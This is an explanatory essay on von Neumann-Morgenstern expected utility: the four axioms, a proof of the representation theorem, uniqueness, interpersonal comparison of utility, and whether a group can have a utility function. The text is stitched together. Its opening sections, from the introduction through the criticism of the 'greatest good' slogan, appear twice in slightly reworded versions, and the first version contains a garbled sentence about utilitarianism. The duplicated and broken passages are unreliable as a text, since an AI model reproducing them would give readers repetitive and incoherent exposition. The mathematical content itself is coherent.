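# Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility: what it proves about one agent, and when a group can have a utility function

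## What question does expected utility theory answer?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice when results depend partly on chance. It concerns a single agent, usually a person, choosing among several options. An agent who conforms to the theory acts as if it assigned a number to each possible outcome, averaged the numbers for each option, weighted by probability, and chose the option with the highest average. The modern version dates from 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The book states a short list of conditions on an agent's preferences, now known as the VNM axioms, under which such numbers exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted the numbers as payoffs for their theory of games, and they published the full proof only in the second edition, in 1947.

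The theory therefore answers a question about one agent: given its preferences, can we describe its choices as maximizing the average of some number, and how much freedom do we have in picking that number? Families, firms and states also choose among risky options, but the theory does not by itself give a group a utility function.

### Preferences, lotteries and averages

To prefer one thing to another is to find it more desirable, or more worth choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many economists identify a preference with a pattern of choice, while most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. This disagreement may matter more for groups than for individuals, since a committee clearly makes choices but it is less certain that it can make judgements.

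An outcome is one of the things that might finally happen. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a stated probability for each, and a sure outcome is a lottery in which one probability is 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took these probabilities to be long-run frequencies, the same for everyone. Later versions of the theory can use the agent's own probabilities.

You calculate the expected value of a lottery by multiplying the number assigned to each outcome by that outcome's probability and adding the results. If outcomes O₁ to Oₙ have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the function u assigns their numbers, the expected utility is p₁u(O₁) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

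The obvious way to rank gambles, by their average payoff in money, works badly. A coin toss that pays 600 on heads and costs 500 on tails has an expected value of 50, yet someone whose whole wealth is 1,000 could sensibly refuse it. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithm of a person's wealth instead. The toss would leave this person with either 1,600 or 500, and the average of the logarithms of those amounts is the logarithm of about 894. That is less than the 1,000 they already have, so someone following Bernoulli's rule would refuse the toss.

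Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from the agent's preferences, rather than from a formula as Bernoulli had, and looked for utilities whose probability-weighted average would match those preferences. They acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

### A ranking and a scale

Suppose a traveller is choosing between three holidays, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. An ordinal utility function records only this ranking, so it can assign the cities 1, 2 and 3, or equally well 1, 2 and 100. This makes averages of ordinal utilities meaningless. With the first set of numbers, a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff averages 2, the same as Bangkok. With the second, it averages 50.5, far above Bangkok, even though the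 traveller's ranking is the same.

A cardinal utility function also describes the gaps between outcomes. We can find them by offering the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff, and varying the chance of Cardiff until she does not mind which she gets. If this happens when the chance is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4, which is also the expected utility of the lottery (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

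We could also have put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, which would have put Bangkok at 4. This second scale is the first multiplied by 4, plus 1. Replacing u by au + b, where a is positive, is called a positive affine transformation, and it leaves all the agent's choices unchanged. It also preserves the ratios of gaps, so on either scale the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. But questions of this kind cannot reveal a natural zero or unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this to the history of heat. People could at first tell only that one body was warmer than another, and thermometers later left only the zero and unit of the scale to be chosen.

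Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves raised the objection that this procedure assumes what it sets out to find, that one preference can be larger than another. The economist Vilfredo Pareto had already pointed out that a numerical scale would follow if people could recognise equal differences in utility, but von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that reports of such equality rested on any reproducible observation. Their own method uses only a person's choices between two prospects. In their example, a man who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk must choose between a cup of coffee and a glass that is equally likely to hold tea or milk. If he takes the coffee, his preference for coffee over milk is larger than his preference for tea over coffee.

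The general form is a line of algebra, which the economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sets out. The statement that one gain is larger than another,

u(A′) − u(A) > u(B′) − u(B),

rearranges to

½u(A′) + ½u(B) > ½u(B′) + ½u(A),

and the second line simply describes a preference for one coin toss over another. So comparisons of differences have a meaning in behaviour, provided they are one person's differences. Whether they also measure welfare, how well that person's life goes, is a further and disputed matter.

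### Crusoe's problem and everyone else's

Before they discuss utility, von Neumann and Morgenstern contrast two kinds of economy in an argument that bears directly on groups. In the first, Robinson Crusoe has a stock of goods and a set of wants, and he must use the goods to get the most satisfaction. He controls every variable that affects the result except things like the weather, which follows statistical laws, so he can handle it by taking expected values. This is an ordinary maximum problem. Having many variables may make it laborious, but the difficulty is technical.

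Someone in an exchange economy also tries to maximise his result, but he controls only some of the variables that determine it, because it depends on what other people do as well. He can't predict their actions as he would the weather, because they act on their own aims and on what they expect him to do, and he has to form expectations about both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern call this "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems", and they insist that classical mathematics does not deal with it anywhere. Crusoe would face this different kind of problem if he had a trading partner, whereas having more goods to allocate would only make his calculations longer.

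Many economists hoped that very large numbers of participants would remove the difficulty by making each one's influence negligible. Von Neumann and Morgenstern shared the hope but thought nobody had established it, partly because participants may form coalitions. Even if it were true, the economy would consist of many Crusoes, each taking prices as fixed and seeking his own maximum, which is still very different from a single Crusoe.

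Von Neumann and Morgenstern define a Crusoe economy as that of an isolated person "or otherwise organized under a single will". So a thousand people carrying out one plan could face Crusoe's problem, but two people bartering do not. The chapter does not explain how people who start out with different wills come to have a single one.

This is the background to their attack on the slogan that social effort should aim at the "greatest possible good for the greatest possible number". They think the slogan is confused because no principle can tell us to maximise two functions at once when the functions generally reach their maxima at different points. Telling a firm to obtain maximum prices at maximum turnover has the same problem.

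Suppose our traveller has to take her holiday with a friend. Her utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 3/4 and 1, and his are 1, 1/2 and 0. No destination is best for both, so nobody can carry out an instruction to do the best for each. Von Neumann and Morgenstern allow that such an instruction may really mean an order of priority or a weighted average of the aims, but then its defenders should state which. In a weighted average, the result can depend on the weights, the numbers by which we multiply the utilities before adding them. If both friends count equally, Bangkok wins with 1.25 against 1 for either of the others. If her utility counts three times, Cardiff wins with 3 against 2.75 for Bangkok. The friends' preferences among lotteries do not determine the weights. The zero and unit of each friend's scale are arbitrary, so their utilities cannot simply be added.

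As a criticism of utilitarianism, I think a defender could fairly reply, this hits the slogan harder than the doctrine.

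## What question does expected utility theory answer?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice when results depend partly on chance. It concerns a single agent, usually a person, who faces several options. An agent who conforms to the theory acts as if it assigned a number to each possible outcome, averaged each option's numbers, weighted by probability, and chose the option with the highest average. The modern version dates from 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The book gives a short list of conditions on an agent's preferences, the VNM axioms, under which such numbers exist. The full proof first appeared in the second edition, in 1947.

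The theory is therefore about whether one agent's preferences let us describe its choices as pursuing the highest average of some number, and how much freedom we have in picking that number. Families, firms and states also choose among risky options, but the theory does not by itself supply a utility function for a group.

### Preferences, lotteries and averages

To prefer one thing to another is to find it more desirable, or more worth choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), many economists identify a preference with a pattern of choice, while most philosophers and decision theorists take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. This disagreement may matter more for groups than for individuals, since a committee clearly makes choices but it is less clear that it makes judgements.

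An outcome is a possible final result. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a stated probability for each, and a sure outcome is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took these probabilities to be long-run frequencies. Later versions of the theory let the agent assign its own probabilities.

The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the numbers assigned to its outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If outcomes O₁ to Oₙ have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the function u assigns the numbers, the expected utility is p₁u(O₁) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

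Averaging the amounts of money a gamble could pay is a poor way to judge it. A coin toss that pays 600 on heads and costs 500 on tails has an expected value of 50, yet someone whose whole wealth is 1,000 could sensibly refuse it. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithm of a person's wealth instead. The toss would leave this person with either 1,600 or 500, and the average of those two logarithms is the logarithm of about 894. That is less than the logarithm of 1,000, so someone who follows Bernoulli's rule refuses the toss.

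Bernoulli picked a formula for utility, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern started from the agent's preferences and looked for numbers whose expected value would rank gambles as the agent does. They wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

### A ranking and a scale

Suppose a traveller is choosing between three holidays, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. An ordinal utility function records only this ranking, so it can assign the cities 1, 2 and 3, or equally 1, 2 and 100. Averages of these numbers are therefore meaningless. With the first set, a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff averages 2, the same as Bangkok. With the second, it averages 50.5, far above Bangkok, even though the traveller's preferences are the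 same.

A cardinal utility function also shows the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. We can measure these by offering the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff, and varying the chance of Cardiff until she does not mind which she gets. If this happens when the chance is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4, which is also the expected utility of the lottery (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

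We could also have put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, and Bangkok would then be at 4. The second scale is the first multiplied by 4, plus 1. Replacing u by au + b, with a positive, is called a positive affine transformation, and it leaves all the agent's choices unchanged. It also preserves the ratio of gaps. On either scale, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. But more questions of this kind would not reveal a natural zero or unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this to the history of heat. People could at first tell only that one body was warmer than another, and thermometers later fixed the temperature scale except for the choice of zero and unit.

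Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves raised the objection that this procedure assumes what it sets out to find, namely that one preference can be larger than another. The economist Vilfredo Pareto had already pointed out that a numerical scale would follow if people could recognise equal differences in utility, but von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that reports of such differences rested on any reproducible observation. Their own method requires only that a person say which of two prospects they prefer. Suppose a man likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than milk, and is offered either a cup of coffee or a glass that will hold tea or milk with equal chance. If he takes the coffee, his preference for coffee over milk is larger than his preference for tea over coffee.

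The general form is a line of algebra, which the economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, sets out. The statement that one gain is larger than another,

u(A′) − u(A) > u(B′) − u(B),

rearranges to

½u(A′) + ½u(B) > ½u(B′) + ½u(A),

and the second line simply describes a preference for one coin toss over another. So comparisons of differences have a meaning in behaviour, provided they are one person's differences. Whether they also measure welfare, how well that person's life goes, is a further and disputed matter.

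### Crusoe's problem and everyone else's

Before they discuss utility, von Neumann and Morgenstern contrast two kinds of economy in a way that bears directly on groups. In the first, Robinson Crusoe has a stock of goods and a set of wants, and he must use the goods to get the most satisfaction. He controls every variable that affects the result except things like the weather, which follow statistical laws, so he can handle them by taking expected values. This is an ordinary maximum problem. It may be laborious if there are many variables, but the difficulty is technical.

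Someone in an exchange economy also wants the best result, but it depends on other people's actions as well as his own, so he controls only some of the variables in the function he is trying to maximise. He can't treat other people's actions like the weather, because they depend on those people's aims and on what they expect him to do, and he has to form his own expectations about both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern call this "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems", and they insist that classical mathematics nowhere deals with it. A trading partner therefore changes the kind of problem Crusoe has, while more goods to allocate would only make his calculation longer.

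Many economists hoped that a very large number of participants would remove the difficulty by making each one's influence on the rest negligible. Von Neumann and Morgenstern shared the hope but thought nobody had shown that this would happen, partly because participants may form coalitions. Even if it did happen, each participant would be a separate Crusoe, taking prices as fixed and pursuing his own maximum, so the group would still be very different from a single Crusoe with one maximum.

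Von Neumann and Morgenstern define a Crusoe economy as that of an isolated person "or otherwise organized under a single will". The definition depends on there being a single will rather than on the number of people, so a thousand people carrying out one plan could face Crusoe's problem, while two people bartering do not. The chapter does not explain where the single will comes from when the people start out with different ones.

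The same contrast underlies their criticism of the slogan that social effort should aim at the "greatest possible good for the greatest possible number". They consider it muddled because no principle can tell us to maximise two functions at once when the two generally don't reach their maxima at the same point. They compare it to telling a firm to obtain maximum prices at maximum turnover.

Suppose our traveller has to take her holiday with a friend. Her utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 3/4 and 1, and his are 1, 1/2 and 0. No destination is best for both, so nobody can carry out an instruction to do the best for each. Von Neumann and Morgenstern say that anyone who really means some order of priority, or some weighted average of the aims, should state it. With a weighted average, the best destination depends on the weights, the numbers by which we multiply the utilities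 before adding them. If both friends count equally, Bangkok wins with 1.25 against 1 for either of the others. If her utility counts three times as much as his, Cardiff wins with 3 against 2.75 for Bangkok. Neither friend's preferences among lotteries determine the weights. The zero and unit of each scale are also arbitrary, so we cannot simply add the friends' utilities.

The criticism applies more to the slogan than to utilitarianism. A utilitarian who wants the largest sum of utilities, weighted equally, is maximising a single function, which is not self-contradictory. He still has to explain what units the utilities are measured in. Von Neumann and Morgenstern add that people in a market don't aim to maximise such a sum, since each wants his own maximum.

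Von Neumann and Morgenstern concede that interests sometimes run more or less parallel, and that we are then nearer to a simple maximum problem. But two people can rank the outcomes identically and still choose differently. Suppose the friend also ranks Cardiff over Bangkok over Amsterdam, but on a scale where Cardiff is 1 and Amsterdam is 0, his utility for Bangkok is 1/4 and hers is 3/4. Offered Bangkok or a coin toss between the other two, she takes Bangkok and he takes the toss. One utility function would serve for both only if they agreed about every lottery.

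### Comparing one person with another

An interpersonal comparison of utility weighs one person's gain against another's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern disclaim such comparisons twice. After explaining how to measure an individual's utility, they write in a footnote to section 3.3.4 that they "have not obtained any basis for a comparison", quantitative or qualitative, between the utilities of different individuals. In section 3.7.3, after stating the axioms, they write that "we are considering only utilities experienced by one person."

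This is because the zero and unit can be chosen freely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who rank the three holidays the same way and share the 3/4 point of indifference. For one, the options range from living hell to a dream come true, while for the other they range from bad to quite bad. Their choices match, so the same numbers describe both, and those numbers don't help us decide which of them should have Cardiff if the other must settle for Bangkok. The comparison with heat fails here, because we can calibrate two thermometers by putting them in the same bath of water, but the theory of lotteries provides no such common reference for two people's utilities.

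None of this proves that different people's utilities can't be compared. As the philosopher Richard Jeffrey pointed out in *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971), the one-person theory neither depends on such comparisons nor rules them out. He thought the impression that it does rule them out was widespread, and traced it to the assumption that the concept of utility belongs only in the theory of personal decisions.

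The book may have caused some of the confusion. Early in the first chapter, von Neumann and Morgenstern assume for simplicity that everyone is after money, and that money is freely transferable and identical with whatever utility each participant desires. *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability* (Narens and Luce, 1983) traces the comparison problem in game theory to the book's combination of expected utility with a theory of coalitions whose members can transfer utility among themselves. If utility can be transferred like money, one person's loss is another's gain in a common unit. But that unit comes from the assumption about money, which von Neumann and Morgenstern called "mainly opportunistic", and the axioms do not support it. *Retrospective on the Utility Theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern* (Fishburn, 1989) gives the misleading statements about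 the theory still appearing 45 years later as one reason for revisiting the original passages.

### From one agent to a group

A group utility function is a single VNM utility function whose expected value ranks the options of a whole group. The members might reach this ranking by some procedure of their own, or it might belong to someone judging on their behalf, whom Mongin (1994) calls the social planner or moral observer. Either way there has to be a ranking, and von Neumann and Morgenstern noticed that an agent may be unable to say which of two options it prefers, or even that they are equally good. They thought that how often this happens, "both for individuals and for organizations", was an open empirical question.

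The group's ranking must also reflect what its members want. The usual minimum is the Pareto condition, under which the group prefers one option to another whenever every member does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls this the weak Pareto principle. An indifference version requires the group to be indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Neither version requires interpersonal comparison, because both apply only when the members agree and there is nothing to trade off. They therefore do not settle the case of the traveller who wants Cardiff and the friend who wants Amsterdam.

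The group can trivially satisfy all these conditions by adopting the traveller's utility function and ignoring her friend's. It then obeys the VNM axioms because she does, and it meets both versions of the Pareto condition because any unanimous preference is also hers. A group utility function is therefore easy to obtain. It is harder to say what we must add to the one-agent theory to get one that takes every member's preferences into account, and whether we have good reason to add it. The best-known answer is a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955, which assumes that the preferences of the group, or of an observer, already satisfy the VNM axioms.

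## What does the theorem prove about a single agent?

The theorem proves that an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy the four VNM axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Harsanyi's result about groups also relies on these axioms, so what they imply and what they leave open both carry over to it.

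### The four axioms

P ≻ Q means the agent prefers lottery P to lottery Q, P ∼ Q means it is indifferent between them, and P ≿ Q means either holds. For a number p between 0 and 1, the mixture pP + (1 − p)Q is also a lottery, and it gives each outcome p times its probability under P plus 1 − p times its probability under Q. In an example from Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970), P pays $100 with probability 0.3 and $200 with probability 0.7, while Q pays $100 or $300 with equal probability. A mixture of one tenth P and nine tenths Q pays $100 with probability 0.48, $200 with probability 0.07 and $300 with probability 0.45.

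Completeness means that for any two lotteries P and Q,

P ≿ Q or Q ≿ P.

The completeness axiom requires the agent to be able to compare any two lotteries, though it may find them equally good. Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, remarks that someone may be unable to rank two very different alternatives, and explains that dropping the axiom leaves a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent then ranks P at least as high as Q only when every function in the set gives P at least as high an expected utility. A committee that ranks two options only when all its members agree has preferences of this form.

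Transitivity means that

if P ≿ Q and Q ≿ R, then P ≿ R.

Transitivity applies to indifference as well as preference, which makes it stronger than it looks. In Fishburn's example, someone surely prefers $36 to $35 but may be indifferent between either sum and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. Transitivity rules out this combination. In Denti's more extreme example, a person is indifferent between any two sums that differ by less than some tiny amount, and transitivity then implies that they are indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars.

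Continuity means that if P ≻ Q ≻ R, there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, for which

pP + (1 − p)R ≻ Q ≻ qP + (1 − q)R.

Continuity requires that if an agent prefers P to Q and Q to R, then it also prefers P with a small enough chance of R to Q, and Q to R with a small enough chance of P. Fishburn tests this with a choice between $1 for certain and a gamble that pays $2 unless n flips of a penny all land heads, in which case the gambler is executed. Someone who refuses the gamble however large n is violates continuity. With 100 flips, the chance of execution is about one in 10³⁰, and defenders of the axiom point out that people accept bigger risks whenever they cross a street. Without the axiom, representing an agent's preferences may take several utility numbers in order of priority, with survival first and money used only to break ties.

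Independence means that for any lottery R and any p strictly between 0 and 1,

P ≿ Q if and only if pP + (1 − p)R ≿ pQ + (1 − p)R.

Because this works in both directions, it also holds with ≻ or ∼ in place of ≿. Suppose a biased coin lands heads with probability p. On heads you get whichever of P and Q you chose, and on tails you get R either way. Your choice matters only on heads, so you should choose as you would between P and Q alone. Owning a right shoe makes a left shoe more valuable, but a lottery's outcomes can't affect each other's value in this way because you only ever get one of them.

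The axiom can also reduce a hard comparison to an easy one. Fishburn compares two lotteries that look very close. The first pays $50 with probability 0.10, $80 with probability 0.45 and $100 with probability 0.45. The second pays nothing with probability 0.02, $80 with probability 0.45 and $100 with probability 0.53. Each can be seen as a 90% chance of playing the same lottery, which pays $80 or $100 with equal probability. In the remaining 10%, the first pays a certain $50, while the second gives an 80% chance of $100 and otherwise pays nothing. By the axiom, anyone who knows which of those they prefer knows how to rank the two original lotteries. Most of the later argument about whether anyone has to follow the axioms concerns this one.

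### The original list

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own axioms, numbered 3:A to 3:C, do not include independence. The letters u, v and w stand for the things the agent ranks, and an equals sign means indifference.

| Modern axiom | Counterpart in the original list |
|---|---|
| Completeness | 3:A:a. Exactly one of u = v, u > v and u < v holds. |
| Transitivity | 3:A:b. If u > v and v > w, then u > w. |
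| Continuity | 3:B:c and 3:B:d. If w lies between u and v, some mixture of u and v lies below w and some mixture lies above it. |
| Independence | Not stated. 3:B:a and 3:B:b contain something weaker: mixing u with something better improves on u, and mixing it with something worse does the reverse. |
| No separate axiom, since the definition of a mixture takes care of it | 3:C:a and 3:C:b. The order of mixing makes no difference, and a mixture within a mixture reduces to a single one when we multiply the probabilities. |

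The missing axiom confused readers for years. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, explain where it went. The letters u and v stand for whole classes of lotteries among which the agent is indifferent, rather than for single lotteries. To mix two classes, we have to pick a lottery from each and mix those, and the result has to land in the same class whichever ones we pick. So anyone who writes αu + (1 − α)v has already assumed that

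if P ∼ P′, then pP + (1 − p)R ∼ pP′ + (1 − p)R,

which is independence for the case of indifference. Adding masses involves a similar assumption, namely that we can swap an object for another of equal mass without changing the total. Experience supports the assumption about masses. Fishburn and Wakker observe that research on risky choice gives no such support to the assumption about lotteries.

Norman Dalkey saw the hidden step in 1949, but few people noticed. In 1950, Jacob Marschak and John Nash both stated the condition explicitly in the same issue of *Econometrica*, and neither claimed to have invented it. Even the statistician Leonard Savage had thought that conditions like 3:B:a and 3:B:b would be enough, until Paul Samuelson persuaded him otherwise that year. Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion in 1952.

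### The proof

The proof for a finite list of outcomes compares each outcome with lotteries between the best and worst outcomes. It adapts Denti's proof to the form of continuity given above.

Completeness and transitivity let the agent rank the outcomes, so a finite list has a best and a worst. If the agent is indifferent between those two, it is indifferent among all lotteries, and a constant function represents its preferences. Otherwise best ≻ worst, and we can define a standard lottery for each probability p:

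S(p) = p·best + (1 − p)·worst.

*A higher chance of the best outcome is better.* Let p > q ≥ 0. Mixing both sides of best ≻ worst with the worst outcome gives S(p) ≻ worst, by independence. If q is 0, S(q) is the worst outcome, so the proof is complete. Otherwise, S(q) is a mixture of S(p) and the worst outcome, in the proportions q/p and 1 − q/p. This mixture replaces a share of S(p) with something worse, so independence gives S(p) ≻ S(q).

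*Each outcome matches exactly one standard lottery.* An outcome x that is as good as the best matches S(1), and one as bad as the worst matches S(0). Suppose x lies strictly between them. By the previous step, S(p) gets better as p rises from 0 to 1, so it goes from worse than x to better than x at a single point p*. If S(p*) were better than x, continuity would let us mix in a little of the worst outcome and still have something better than x, so the change would have happened earlier. If S(p*) were worse than x, we could likewise mix in a little of the best outcome and still have something worse than x, so the change would happen later. By completeness, then, x ∼ S(p*). No other p works, because the agent is never indifferent between two different standard lotteries. Define u(x) as the p for which x ∼ S(p).

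*Substitute.* Let L be a lottery that gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. By independence, we can replace x₁ with its match S(u(x₁)) and leave the agent indifferent. We then do the same with x₂ and so on, and transitivity links the lottery we started with to the one we finish with. That last lottery contains only the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best is

p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

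This is the expected utility of L, or EU(L) for short, so L ∼ S(EU(L)).

For any two lotteries L and M, L ≿ M exactly when S(EU(L)) ≿ S(EU(M)). Because the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, this holds exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

On this scale, an outcome's utility is a probability p. The agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise.

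The converse is easier to prove. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some u. Any two numbers are comparable, and their order is transitive, so the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The expected utility of pP + (1 − p)R is p·EU(P) + (1 − p)·EU(R), and replacing P with Q changes only the first term, which gives independence. If EU(P) > EU(Q) > EU(R), the mixture has higher expected utility than Q when p is close enough to 1 and lower expected utility when p is close enough to 0, which gives continuity.

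### Uniqueness

Suppose the expected value of another function v also ranks every lottery as the agent does. The agent is indifferent between x and S(u(x)), so v must give them the same value:

v(x) = u(x)·v(best) + (1 − u(x))·v(worst)
= [v(best) − v(worst)]·u(x) + v(worst).

This gives v = au + b, where a = v(best) − v(worst) and b = v(worst). Since the agent prefers the best outcome to the worst, a is positive, so v is a positive affine transformation of u. Conversely, any positive affine transformation of u ranks lotteries the same way u does, because the expected value of au + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b.

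### A worked example

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's tea drinker preferred a cup of coffee to a glass that was equally likely to hold tea or milk. Suppose we raise the chance of tea until he is indifferent, and this happens at 0.7:

coffee ∼ 0.7 tea + 0.3 milk.

The utilities of tea, coffee and milk are then 1, 0.7 and 0. Now offer him two prospects that he has never considered, an even chance of tea or milk and a 60% chance of coffee with milk otherwise. Their expected utilities are

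0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50 and 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.42,

so the theorem commits him to the even chance of tea. We can reach the same answer without mentioning utility, by putting the matching lottery in place of the coffee:

0.6 coffee + 0.4 milk ∼ 0.6(0.7 tea + 0.3 milk) + 0.4 milk = 0.42 tea + 0.58 milk.

He is really choosing between a 50% and a 42% chance of tea, with milk otherwise, and he prefers tea to milk.

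A positive affine transformation of these utilities would change none of this. Squaring them gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which keeps the drinks in the same order, but the even chance of tea or milk now scores 0.50, more than the 0.49 for coffee. The man prefers the coffee, so the squares are not a VNM utility for him.

We can also add a drink he likes better than tea, using a method from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Suppose he finds a guaranteed cup of tea exactly as good as an even chance of cocoa or milk. Half the utility of cocoa must then equal 1, so cocoa has utility 2.

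### What follows and what does not

The theorem doesn't rule out any single choice between two lotteries, apart from trivial cases such as picking a smaller chance of the drink you like better. If the tea drinker takes the 60% chance of coffee, he may simply like coffee more than we thought. But he can't satisfy the axioms if he makes that choice while also preferring tea to milk and being indifferent at 0.7. The axioms constrain choices so tightly that, with ten outcomes, a ranking of the outcomes and eight matching probabilities determine every choice among infinitely many lotteries.

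As with the traveller's holidays, ratios of utility differences have a definite meaning. The step in utility from milk to coffee is 7/3 times the step from coffee to tea, which means he is indifferent between coffee and a gamble with 7 to 3 odds of tea against milk. Ratios of the utilities themselves mean nothing, because the zero is arbitrary.

The theorem is often one step in a longer argument. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lays out three premises that together lead to the conclusion that a rational agent ranks lotteries by expected utility. The first is that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, the second is that preferences that satisfy the axioms have an expected-utility representation, and the third is that the function in this representation is the agent's true utility function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved only the second, so the other two need separate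 support.

The axioms also don't tell anyone what to value. A man can satisfy them whether he prefers milk to tea or tea to milk. They don't require an agent to be selfish either, because an outcome can be something that happens to another person. Someone who cares only about a neighbour's drinks still has a VNM utility function if their preferences satisfy the axioms. And the agent doesn't need to calculate anything. We constructed the number 0.7 from the man's choices, so we can't explain his taste for coffee by its high utility.

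The utilities don't necessarily measure strength of feeling, because 0.7 could describe two quite different men. One likes coffee nearly as much as tea and has no particular attitude to risk. The other gets only half as much extra enjoyment from coffee as from tea, compared with milk, but dislikes gambling and wants good odds before he gives up a guaranteed cup. They make the same choices among these lotteries. Mongin (1997) explains in *Expected Utility Theory* that measuring intensity of preference takes a further axiom, one that makes comparisons of intensity meaningful. That axiom yields its own function, which the VNM axioms don't require to be a positive affine transformation of the VNM utility. According to Mongin, most economists accepted this after a long controversy in the 1950s, but Harsanyi did not, and his disagreement matters when we ask whether the utilities measure welfare.

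The theorem also assumes far more preferences than anyone reveals by choosing. Fishburn uses every lottery on the outcomes, including many that correspond to no available course of action, partly because this makes the mathematics easier and partly because simple imaginary lotteries are convenient for estimating utilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that some of these choices would be strange, such as one between peace in Syria for certain and a lottery that yields either peace in Syria or the ability to play the piano. Anyone who believed they faced that choice would have changed their beliefs about many other things. It seems safer to treat the theorem's preferences as the agent's present ranking of prospects, which the agent's choices reflect only imperfectly.

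### What an outcome has to include

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses an example from the philosopher John Broome in which a man called Maurice appears to violate transitivity. Given a choice between Rome and the mountains, Maurice goes to Rome, because mountains frighten him. Given a choice between Rome and home, he stays home, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he goes to the mountains, because staying home would be cowardly.

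Maurice's preferences are circular only if staying at home counts as a single outcome. For him it is two outcomes, because staying at home is cowardly if he has refused the mountains but not if he has refused Rome. Once we separate them, he has an ordinary ranking: home without cowardice, then Rome, then the mountains, then home with cowardice. So a description of an outcome must include everything about it that the agent cares about. Otherwise we may call an agent inconsistent when we have only misdescribed its options.

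If we could split one outcome into two whenever we liked, the axioms would rule out no set of choices. So we may separate outcomes only where the difference matters to the agent, and we need some evidence of that beyond the choice that seemed to violate the axioms. Fuller descriptions also make completeness more demanding. Maurice now has to rank staying at home after refusing Rome against staying at home after refusing the mountains, even though nobody could offer him that choice, because each description includes the alternative he refused.

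### Why the source of chance must not matter

The theory defines a lottery only by its outcomes and their probabilities. A coin and a roulette wheel that give the same chances of the same drinks are therefore the same lottery. A single draw and a sequence of draws are also the same lottery if they lead to the same final probabilities. Some presentations make this second equivalence a separate axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries. Mongin notes that the standard notation satisfies it automatically, even though it is a real claim about behaviour that people sometimes violate. Fishburn concedes that a two-stage gamble and its one-stage equivalent differ psychologically, since someone might find two stages more exciting.

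We used this assumption in the proof when we collapsed a lottery of standard lotteries into a single chance of the best outcome. An agent who enjoyed the extra draw for its own sake would not be indifferent between the two. Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, stresses that the theory leaves out any utility or disutility of gambling itself, and thinks many misreadings of VNM utility come from overlooking this.

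We can write suspense into the outcomes, as we did with Maurice's cowardice, when it is a fixed extra, so that "tea after a draw" differs from "tea served straight away". But suspense usually depends on the odds. Suppose the tea drinker values tea won on an even chance more than tea won on a near certainty. The outcome is then "tea won on an even chance", and the theory requires him to rank a lottery that gives that outcome with probability 0.9, which makes no sense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern still thought their postulates plausible, and wrote that a specific utility of gambling "cannot be formulated free of contradiction on this level".

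### When nobody supplies the probabilities

So far every lottery has come with stated probabilities. Elections and the weather have no stated probabilities, and people may disagree about how likely each outcome is. Subjective expected utility extends the theory to such cases by deriving both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

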